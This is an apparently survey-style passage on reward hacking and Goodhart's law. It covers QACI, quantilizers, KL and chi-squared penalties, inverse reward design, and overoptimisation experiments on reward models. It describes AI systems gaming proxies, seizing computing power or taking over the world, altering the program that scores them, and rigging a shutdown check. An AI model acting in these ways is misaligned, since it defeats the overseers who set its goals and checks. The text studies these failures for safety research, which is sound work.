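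The calculation also runs on a physical computer. The AI would have a reason to take over other machines, because more computing power would improve its estimates and so its chance of finding a high-scoring action. Leake says that such an AI would take over the world for its computing power if it could, and might destroy itself in the process. The proposed solution is to isolate the AI so that it can affect the outside world only through the action it chooses. Leake lists how to do this as an open problem. The isolation would have to withstand an AI capable of designing a superintelligence, and it would no longer protect anyone once people ran the command the AI had chosen.

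### When the formula finds the wrong file

The formula may assign weight to places that don't contain the growers' file, or find an answer that no grower wrote. An early draft, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, acknowledges that its method for extracting data would return garbage in the great majority of worlds. The hope was that the correct cases would produce a consistent signal and the rest would cancel out.

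In some cases, this could work even if the correct location has only 1% of the total weight. Suppose the grower's answer there gives good commands a score of 0.9 and bad ones 0.1, which puts good commands ahead by 0.008 in the final average. Suppose also that the other 99% is divided equally among a million unrelated locations, each giving every command a random score between 0 and 1. Their combined effect typically varies by only about 0.0003 from one command to another, so good commands still score higher than bad ones in any search of realistic size.

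But formal-goal alignment is supposed to give good results when an unbounded reasoner maximises the expression exactly, over all possible commands. There are about 10³⁰¹ commands of 1,000 bits. The luckiest would gain about 0.011 from the random scores, more than 0.008. If only a handful of the commands were good, the command with the highest score would be a bad one.

Far fewer errors can mislead the AI if they are not random. Suppose one hostile location has 2% of the weight and gives a score of 1 to a single harmful command and 0 to everything else. That command gains 0.02, more than twice the advantage of a good command. Leake distinguishes "naive" mislocations, which might cancel out, from "adversarial" ones, which would not. An adversarial mislocation might come from an alien civilisation, or from an AI that somebody launches in the altered world and that fills its surroundings with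 fake answer files.

The second possibility resembles the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's argument that the universal prior may be malign. Some short programs describe simple universes that last long enough for intelligent beings to evolve. These beings might realise that somebody elsewhere makes decisions using a universal prior, and that their own universe is among the hypotheses. They could then make the part of their universe that the prior treats as output match everything that person has observed. Their program would fit the evidence perfectly until an important decision, when they could change the output to get the decision they want.

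The deception works only if their program has at least as much weight as an honest one. An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe, which might take 1,000 bits, and then the observer's place in it, which might take another 500. The beings' universe might also take 1,000 bits, but they could write their output somewhere that takes only 100 bits to specify, and they can work out which observers are worth deceiving. Even if they divided their efforts equally among 2²⁰⁰ observers, their prediction for each would have a weight of 2^(−1,300), compared with 2^(−1,500) for the honest program. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The argument also requires beings who care about influencing other universes and can predict what observers there will see.

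A strong penalty on long computations would give such beings negligible weight, since they appear only after their universe has run for a very long time. Leake rejects a penalty that grows exponentially with time, partly because it would make our own universe's weight negligible too. The milder 1/n² rule gives a civilisation that appears after 10¹⁰⁰ steps a factor of about 10⁻²⁰⁰, which is small but could be larger than the weight of a complicated honest hypothesis.

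Leake and Persson propose several defences. For each way of finding a file, the formula uses only the matching worlds closest in time, so that the grower's answer should come before any fakes. The formula also requires the grower's answer to carry a signature, a long string computed from the answer. Computing it should be too hard for the AI and for the programs that locate files, but feasible for the people outside. Leake and Persson suggest a signature that needs a quantum computer, with the AI restricted to ordinary ones. This would not by itself stop a civilisation that has quantum computers. Rose, the bargaining rule that might replace the average, is meant to reduce the influence of hypotheses that make threats.

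Leake also hopes that the people in the imagined weeks would find a decision theory that removes the remaining danger. The dialogue leaves several problems open. If quantum physics implies that every possible outcome occurs in some branch of the world, an alien AI might generate random files until one matched the growers' file in some branch. Somebody might also launch a dangerous AI during the altered week, before the grower had finished her answer.

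### Whether people could write the answer

People rarely decide what is right by applying a formula. They recognise kindness or cruelty in particular cases, often without being able to define them, so any formula they wrote might conflict with their judgement. QACI partly avoids this objection because the designers only have to formalise a way of referring to people. The grower could even return a scoring function that calls QACI once for each action, so that another version of herself judges that action.

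However, the highest score would then go to whichever action most impressed her. If the action is a long program that builds another AI, she may be unable to tell a safe program from one that only looks safe. An exact maximiser considers every possible program, including any that would fool her. She could spend many more weeks studying each one, but only if she knew she needed the time. This is the extremal failure that Demski and Garrabrant expect of human judgement under strong optimisation, and making the formula unambiguous does not prevent it.

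Another worry is that the AI would be stuck for ever with the values people held before its launch. Leake replies that reasonable people would use their answer to ask for a world in which everyone can keep reflecting and philosophy can continue, rather than to impose their present tastes. They would want to make permanent only their deepest commitments, such as never coming to wish suffering on everyone. This argument depends on the designers choosing reasonable people, and on those people staying reasonable through a long series of weeks in which they communicate only with versions of themselves.

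### Where the work stands

In the founding announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake described QACI as the group's main agenda and predicted significant progress within months to years. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) still listed it among the theoretical agendas that had produced public work that year. This is the latest clear sign of activity, and it is uncertain whether anyone continued to develop QACI in 2025 or 2026.

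Kosoy's wider research programme has continued. ALTER (2025), an Israeli organisation that previously housed her team, reported in mid-2025 that the team had become a separate organisation with additional funding. A colleague had presented a paper at COLT, a conference on learning theory, and Kosoy had a journal paper on the way. This progress doesn't show that PreDCA is any closer to being usable.

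More researchers now work on a narrower use of mathematics, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) calls "guaranteed-safe AI". An AI produces something such as a control program, together with a quantitative guarantee that the output meets a formal safety specification, given a model of the world. The growers might specify that the temperature around the plants must stay between 15 and 25 °C, without trying to define everything they value. According to Arb Research, this approach still has to solve the problem of ontology, because somebody must connect the specification's terms to real things. In November 2025 the British research funder ARIA redirected its own programme in this area. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI systems had improved so quickly that ARIA decided to broaden its mathematical toolkit instead of paying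 for specialised AI systems to use it.

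## Proposals to limit how hard a proxy is optimised

Leake wanted an objective that would stay safe however hard an AI pursued it. Other researchers start with a flawed U and try to limit the damage, either by keeping the AI close to behaviour people already trust or by giving it a reason to doubt U.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design called the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an AI tasked with making money on the stock market, which acts without regard to whether it crashes the market.

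A quantilizer needs a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the heating schedules the growers would have set by hand. It ranks these actions by expected U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its original probability. With q = 1 it imitates the growers, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary maximiser.

Suppose the base distribution gives an action a the probability p(a). Keeping only a fraction q of the distribution and rescaling it multiplies each remaining probability by 1/q, so the quantilizer picks a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm that a does, which can be any quantity that is never negative. Then

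average harm = the sum of P(a) × c(a) ≤ the sum of (p(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × the base distribution's average harm,

where P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of picking a. If one in a million of the growers' own schedules would ruin the greenhouse, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 ruins it at most once in 10,000 choices. Nobody needs to know which schedules are the dangerous ones.

No other rule that offers this protection against every possible kind of harm achieves a higher expected U. If a rule picked some action more than 1/q times as often as the growers would, it would break the bound in the case where only that action is harmful. A rule that stays within the bound therefore maximises expected U by picking the highest-ranked actions 1/q times as often as the growers would, which is what a quantilizer does.

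*Another view of quantilizers* (Taylor, 2016) reaches the same design from Goodhart's law. It assumes that U estimates V well on average over the base distribution, but that the errors could fall on any actions. A maximiser may then choose a rare action that U gets badly wrong, since an error there barely affects the average. For a suitable q, a quantilizer gives the highest worst-case V. If even that is below zero, the agent should do nothing.

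The table applies a quantilizer to the extremal greenhouse example, in which V equals U up to 2 and then falls by 3 for each further unit of U. Over all the old schedules, U exceeds V by 0.034 on average, so the guaranteed V is the average U minus 0.034/q.

| Fraction kept (q) | Average U | Average V | Guaranteed V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
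| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | −2.1 | −30.6 |

Keeping the top tenth of the old schedules works well, but keeping only the top hundredth loses all of the gain, because about 2% of them were already past the turning point. The 1/q bound, where q is the fraction kept, is useful only when harmful actions are much rarer than q.

### Where the 1/q bound is weak

The bound is therefore only as good as the base distribution. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) assumes that people may leave some failures out of an objective but should not leave out the mistakes they often make themselves. Even then, ordinary actions may do large amounts of harm and good that roughly cancel out. A quantilizer that selects on an incomplete U can multiply the harm without keeping the good.

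It is also unclear where the distribution would come from. A model of the growers accurate enough to predict their next schedule with near certainty would leave the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes. If the growers would think of a solution only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would almost never find it.

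Repeated decisions weaken the bound much faster. A controller that chooses from the better half of the possible settings every hour can make a particular sequence of 24 settings about 17 million times as likely as before. A nearby computer might record whether the heater is on or off each minute as a string of ones and zeros, and eventually run the string as a program. The controller could then write a dangerous program even though no single choice would be more than twice as likely as before.

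The controller could instead rank whole plans and keep the top fraction, which restores the 1/q bound but lowers performance. Suppose it makes two decisions, each scored uniformly between 0 and 1. Keeping the top eighth of options for each decision gives an average total score of 1.88 and can multiply harm by up to 64, while keeping the top eighth of pairs gives 1.67 and limits the multiplier to 8. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it treats the unknown harm as a penalty added at each step. In the recorded-program example, the harm comes from the combination of decisions, so the model's states would have to include the whole string.

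A quantilizer may also build an optimiser stronger than itself. One of the schedules a grower might produce is a program that maximises the thermometer readings without limit. It would score very well, so it would probably be in the top 1% and become a hundred times as likely as under the base distribution. The bound still holds, but the new program could do far more damage than a bad schedule. If the base distribution consisted of random short programs instead of things people do, such a program might not be rare.

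The bound covers both extremal and causal failures, as long as they are rare in the base distribution. Milder selection also reduces the regressional shortfall but does not remove it. An adversary can defeat the bound by getting harmful actions into the base distribution, as the contractor who supplies heating schedules could.

The bound holds even if the controller's model of the world is inaccurate, since bad predictions only change the ranking. In this respect quantilizers suit an embedded agent. But the proof is dualistic because it treats the chosen action as the agent's only effect and ignores any side effects of the calculation. It also assumes that an action does the same harm whoever chooses it. For example, growers who check each other's schedules might stop checking once a machine produces them, so a bad schedule could do more harm. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer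 more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed error

Developers of language models use a looser limit. They train with a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is fairly accurate. Some adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable β exists for some proxies, but it does not help developers find it.

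A quantilizer limits the ratio of any action's new probability to its original probability. A KL penalty limits only the average logarithm of that ratio, so a model can make a very rare output many times more likely with little penalty, provided that the output remains rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this makes the penalty unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores and any target, there are policies with an average score above the target and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

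The proof raises the total probability of scores above a threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Since each of these scores exceeds t, together they add at least c to the average. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability increased. With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t rises.

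The table shows this for the power-law error from the earlier example, which exceeds x with probability x^(−2.5), with c = 10.

| Threshold | Original chance of exceeding it | New chance | Rise in average score | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 16.5 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.1% | 16.7 | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.001% | 16.7 | 0.0002 |

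If the error is independent of V, the average V does not change. With an exponential error, which is on the borderline between light and heavy tails, raising the average score by 10 in this way takes about 10 nats at every threshold.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and the error are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the average V grow without limit. They reach similar conclusions for selection by threshold, the setting in which El-Mhamdi and Hoang separately showed that the tail of the error matters. The result depends on independence. In one of their examples, V is standard normal, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every value of V, yet extreme selection cannot push the average V above 1, because among options with very high proxy scores,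 mediocre ones with large positive errors are far more common than excellent ones.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They gave each model 30,000 random strings of tokens, and Starling another 16,000 passages written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores looked approximately normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the chatbot's text. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

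Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot. Using that string 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from the original chatbot. Picking the best of a million ordinary replies would raise the average far more, with a smaller divergence.

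These measurements suggest, but don't prove, that the two models' errors are light-tailed. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and it measured U, not the gap between U and V. Results from two reward models from 2024 or earlier are also weak evidence about other sources of reward, such as a trading agent's profits, which are heavy-tailed by nature. Developers could prevent this kind of failure by capping the reward, but a trading agent with a capped reward would ignore the largest gains and losses.

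The theorem also proves only that bad policies with high scores exist. Kwa and colleagues note that these policies are not the unique optimum, and that the outcome depends on the training process. Training reinforces outputs that the model produces, and one with a probability of 1 in 10¹⁵ would practically never appear. Kwa and colleagues are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once a model has found a rare output with an enormous score, making that output more extreme can raise the model's overall score more than keeping its other replies good.

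In experiments, strong optimisation does make language models worse, even though these reward models seem light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that depend on V. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

A KL penalty mainly defends against extremal failure, since it discourages outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. It gives little protection against causal failure if the misleading feature is common in ordinary text. For example, replies can get much longer without any one of them being unusual. The theorems are dualistic because they assume that the score depends only on the finished text. An agent that can run commands might use a few ordinary-looking words to alter the program that scores it, and this would barely increase the penalty.

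### Chi-squared penalties and a definition of reward hacking

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue for a stricter penalty, based on a definition of the failure it should prevent. They call U a proxy for V if the two have a positive correlation r over the situations and actions that arise under a base policy, such as the growers' old way of running the greenhouse. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for U achieves a lower V than the base policy. An earlier definition required a safe proxy to be equivalent to V apart from scale, which almost no real proxy is.

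In one example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The designers want short journeys and use average speed as the proxy, which works well for ordinary driving. The cars learn to block the slip roads on to the motorway. This raises the average speed by speeding up traffic on the motorway, but the drivers on the slip roads never reach their destinations.

The penalty uses the chi-squared divergence, χ², which is the average over the new policy's behaviour of the ratio of new to old probability, minus one. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

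gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in U − √((1 − r²) × χ²)),

where both gains are relative to the base policy and in units of that policy's standard deviations. If the right-hand side is above zero, V has improved. A better correlation permits a larger departure from the base policy.

The inequality also applies to a quantilizer, for which χ² is 1/q − 1. In the extremal greenhouse example, r is about 0.95. If the growers keep the top tenth of schedules, χ² is 9, and the theorem guarantees that V rises by at least 0.85. The actual rise is about 1.4. If they keep the top hundredth, χ² is 99 and the lower bound is −0.34, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, and the actual rise is almost zero.

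Chi-squared (χ²) divergence is harder to evade because it averages the ratio itself rather than its logarithm. In the power-law table, the KL divergence falls towards zero as the threshold rises, while χ² grows from 1,000 to 10,000 to 100,000. This protection depends on the scores having a finite variance, which the definition of correlation also requires. If the error exceeded x with probability x^(−1.5), its variance would be infinite, and χ² would shrink to zero too.

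Laidlaw and colleagues' second change is to compare how often each of the two policies reaches each situation and takes each action there, a distribution called the occupancy measure. Developers usually compare only the policies' choices in each situation, but small differences in choices can accumulate when an agent takes many actions in a row. In a simulation of insulin treatment for diabetes, the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks close to the base policy, yet it leads to glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty on choices alone can guarantee an improvement in V. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single reply, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

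The five tasks in the experiments were the traffic and insulin simulations, a simulated pandemic, a chatbot and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives the true reward, where higher is better. Each figure is the median of five runs at whichever penalty strength worked best.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on V |
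|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. The new penalty made the biggest difference in the insulin and tomato tasks. For the chatbot, its advantage over the KL penalty was smaller than the KL penalty's variation between runs. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on occupancy did better than the new penalty when calculated from situations alone, without actions.

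The comparison also makes all the penalties look better than they would in real use. The researchers chose the best strength by looking at V, which designers usually cannot do, and the chatbot's V was itself a larger reward model.

The guarantee covers both extremal and causal failures, because it allows for any way the correlation might break down away from the base policy. It does not cover an adversary whose good behaviour under the base policy created the correlation. The tomato task shows that the method can discourage an agent from fooling its sensors, provided that the model of the task includes that possibility. However, the theorem is still dualistic about the penalty, because it assumes that the agent cannot interfere with the separate neural network that in practice has to estimate the occupancy divergence.

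### Treating the proxy as evidence about the goal

The penalties above limit how far the AI can pursue U, but the AI still takes U literally. In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), the AI instead treats U as evidence about V. Designers write an objective with particular situations in mind, so the AI should trust it in those situations and be unsure of it elsewhere.

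The method assumes that designers tend to choose a U that leads to good results, by the standard of V, in the environment they are thinking of. Formally, the probability that designers with true objective V write down U is proportional to

exp(β × the average V that an AI pursuing U would achieve in the training environment).

Here β measures how good the designers are at writing objectives, and is not the β of the KL penalty. The AI starts with a prior over possible true objectives and updates it with Bayes' rule. If two objectives would have led the designers to write the same U, the evidence does not favour either.

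Suppose the growers wrote the thermometer score when their heaters could not exceed 25 °C, and then bought stronger ones. One hypothesis is that V rises by 1 per degree at every temperature, and another is that it rises by 1 per degree up to 25 °C and then falls by 2 per degree. Data from the old greenhouse fit both. If the controller gives the first hypothesis an 80% probability, each degree above 25 adds 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 on average, so a controller that maximises the average keeps heating despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the AI draw a sample of possible objectives and choose the plan with the best worst case among them, which in this example means stopping at 25 °C. The AI has to measure each plan's value relative to some reference, such as typical results in training, because the zero point of a reward is arbitrary. A later paper, *Risk-averse Batch Active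 Inverse Reward Design* (2023), describes the aim as avoiding actions whose reward varies widely across the likely objectives.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps that a robot had to cross. The designer's training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the objective favoured dirt. The test maps were 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten to mention. A robot that took the objective literally would drive through the lava if that was the shortest route. The robot that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when it had a separate indicator for each type of terrain. When two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava, it also resisted this form of reward hacking by heading for targets that both sensors recognised.

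In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no indicator for lava. The method still worked well when the designer's objective was a simple function of those measurements. All methods did much worse when the objective depended on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it sometimes classified lava as a target.

The approach fails if V is not among the AI's hypotheses. Suppose every objective the controller considers depends on temperature alone, while the real crop also needs light. The hypotheses may assign different values to 30 °C, but under all of them darkness does no harm. Turning off the lamps to save power for the heaters therefore doesn't lower the worst-case value, even though it harms the crop. More evidence would only help the controller choose among objectives that all omit light. The agent that considered only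 two biased coins had the same problem, and Arbital's example of an AI that stops listening to protests once it has finished learning the wrong target is similar.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that the prior must include a reasonable approximation to the true objective. Their experiments considered only linear functions of the measurements, which they expect would fail if the measurements were, for instance, the colours of the squares. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), also assumes that the true objective is among the hypotheses. The method further assumes that designers make independent mistakes, when they may well make the same mistake repeatedly. It also makes a cautious robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. Asking the designers about unfamiliar cases would help the robot learn that the gold is worth collecting, but it would not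 help with a feature that the hypotheses leave out.

When its assumptions hold, inverse reward design addresses extremal failure, as well as causal failure when features that occurred together in training no longer do. It does not address an adversary, because it assumes U is an honest attempt to describe V. The model is also dualistic, in that the AI knows how its world works and can plan in it but cannot influence the designers or the record of what they wrote.

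### Checking a plan against goals it was not optimised for

The forum post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares a plan that exploits its objective to an overfitted model, which fits its training data but fails on new data. Researchers detect overfitting by testing a model on data they kept out of training. The post suggests describing the desired outcome in many overlapping ways, optimising for some of them, and using the rest as a check.

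For example, the growers could have the controller look for a schedule that keeps the air around the plants at 22 °C with normal fuel use. They would withhold other criteria for a good week, such as ordinary humidity and green leaves in the office samples. A schedule that heats only the thermometers would probably fail the withheld criteria. If a schedule met them without having been optimised to do so, that would be good evidence that the objective was sound.

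The evidence gets weaker if the growers keep revising the objective until a plan passes. If each flawed version has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, there is an 88% chance that at least one of twenty versions will pass. A more serious problem is that a capable planner that knows about the check will look for a way past it.

The post proposes that the AI pursue its objective if that objective is correctly specified, and otherwise shut down. The AI's only evidence about whether the objective is correctly specified should be whether a plan made purely for that objective would pass the check. The AI should treat the result like a fact about the past, which it can discover but not change, so that it has no reason to rig the check. As a precaution, designers can give shutting down a higher value than success, so that if the AI does rig the check, it will do so in order to shut down.

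One commenter on the post objects that Goodhart failures and clever unexpected solutions have the same structure, so a check that blocks one will block the other. The author replies that the check should contain only things people want, not guesses about what a solution will look like. Another commenter doubts that the conditional goal removes the incentive to cheat, because an AI that prefers carrying out a good plan to shutting down may try to make that plan more likely to pass. The author compares the check to a medical test, which a patient has no wish to falsify because the result determines what to do next. But patients want to be well, and the analogy fails unless the AI similarly wants to pursue the objective only when that objective is correct.

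The post targets extremal and causal failures and contains no theorem. Its central assumption is that the AI can run the test plan through a planner that has no evidence that it is being tested. Designers can easily arrange this for a dualistic agent because they control everything it observes. An embedded controller runs the test on the same computer that will later carry out the plan, and an accurate model of the greenhouse would include that computer and what it is doing. The better the controller models itself, the more its designers have to hide from the planner for the test to be informative.

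## Controlled experiments on over-optimised proxies

Designers who want to limit optimisation need to know where it starts to do harm. Experimenters can look for that point directly if they choose a V they can measure. Early experiments used simulations and small reward models. Since 2025, researchers have also studied language models that can reach the tests, files or people that determine their score.

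### A gold model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided the cost of collecting human judgements by using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model scored pairs of replies, and the higher-scoring reply was always labelled as the better one. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each small reward model and tracked the gold score. The small model's score was U, and the gold score stood in for V.

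As optimisation increased, the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to this score for each method. In the table, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are coefficients that depend on the reward model. The table's last three rows are derived from the formulas.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
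| Peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β × e^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost | at 4 times the peak's KL divergence | at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence |

With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n reaches its maximum gain of 1.25 standard deviations at 6.25 nats, or when choosing from about 1,400 replies. Choosing from about 200 billion replies would eliminate the gain.

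The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This qualifies the claim by Maier and colleagues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. However, the forecast from weaker optimisation required gold scores, and developers who had those would not need a proxy.

Larger reward models had a smaller β. If α stays the same, halving β doubles the peak gold score for best-of-n and moves the peak to four times the KL divergence. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. One pass through four times as much data improved the gold score substantially, but repeating the original data four times did not improve it.

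The size of the language model mattered less. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between methods. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

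"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the gold score's early shortfall to regressional Goodhart and its later decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. If the proxy's only errors had been independent and normally distributed, the gold score would have kept rising.

One test question was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 replies, according to a small reward model, was the right answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the right answer.

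The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but not how well the gold model matches human judgements. Gao and colleagues call this their main limitation. Because the gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, they may have made some of the same mistakes, which would make the proxies look better than they were.

### How much optimisation the data can support

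Some developers train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgements replace the gold model. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

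Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. For an idealised case in which the values of different replies are independent and normally distributed, they prove that the gain in V is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of V among the possible replies, and p is the share of replies relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling. More data raises it slowly; with p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises it by about 37%.

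To test the formula, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had it pick the best of up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts. A straight line in √ln M explained 97–99% of the variation in the peak gold score (R²). When they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels, it explained about 95–96%. For the smallest proxy, a line in ln M fitted about as well, so the experiment does not firmly establish the square root for that proxy.

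The theorem limits the gain but does not predict a decline. In the proof, the proxy is exactly the expected V given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder can't lower the average V. A decline like the one in the 2022 experiments therefore means that the reward model rates some replies higher than its data support, which is a failure of the calibration that Demski asked for. Aouad and colleagues still relied on a gold model and used its scores to locate each peak. They leave tests with human judgements, and with language models trained instead of filtered, to future work.

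*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the rise and fall of V as inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. The fall must depend on the proxy's errors, since V keeps rising with n in the regressional greenhouse example. The paper also presents HedgeTune, an algorithm for finding how much selection to apply before V starts to fall.

### More capable agents with flawed rewards

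Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's ability in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations and trained neural networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Behaviour changed suddenly |
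|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Penalty for health costs too small | No | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
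| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk instead of total cost | Yes | No |

In the traffic task that rewards average speed, small networks let their self-driving cars merge from the slip road, which slowed the motorway slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the cars from merging at all, which blocked the slip road. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. A developer extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

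In most tasks the proxy and true rewards had a strong positive correlation, even under the policies that exploited the difference between them, so the proxies were not obviously bad. Training time mattered as well as network size. In the Atari game, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on the movement proxy eventually lowered the true reward.

Whether a result counts as a failure depends on the chosen V. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used so much insulin that the total cost rose, with insulin priced at $0.32 a unit and each emergency visit at $1,350. That is a failure if V measures total cost, but a patient who could afford the insulin might well prefer the treatment.

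In one version of the Atari game, the agent earned proxy reward for surviving without shooting. Agents with larger networks flew better, so they passed more checkpoints and also scored more points. This is a small example of the optimistic case from the omission theorems, in which the things people value keep increasing together as the agent improves.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing them with a smaller network that they trusted. They measured how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, a test on which guessing would score 50%. The best result was 89%, but each of the three detectors fell below 60% on at least one task.

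### How often the true reward falls

Pan and colleagues designed their proxies to be flawed, whereas Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used random rewards to see how often optimising a proxy eventually lowers the true reward. They generated small decision problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. For each problem they drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments.

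That figure counts every fall, however small, and depends on how the researchers sampled the rewards. It shows that a fall does not require a specially designed proxy, but it is not an estimate for real systems.

Their explanation is geometric. In these problems, the total reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The achievable combinations of frequencies form a region with flat sides. An optimiser moves in the direction that raises U fastest until it reaches a side, then moves along that side in whatever direction still raises U. Moving along the side can lower V even if the earlier movement raised it.

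The greenhouse can illustrate this. Suppose the heaters and lamps share ten units of power, V is heat plus twice the light, and U is twice the heat plus the light. The controller starts with two units of each and adds two units of heat for every unit of light. It runs out of power at six units of heat and four of light, and by then V has risen from 6 to 14. Now it can raise U only by moving power from the lamps to the heaters. It does so until the lamps are off, and V falls to 10.

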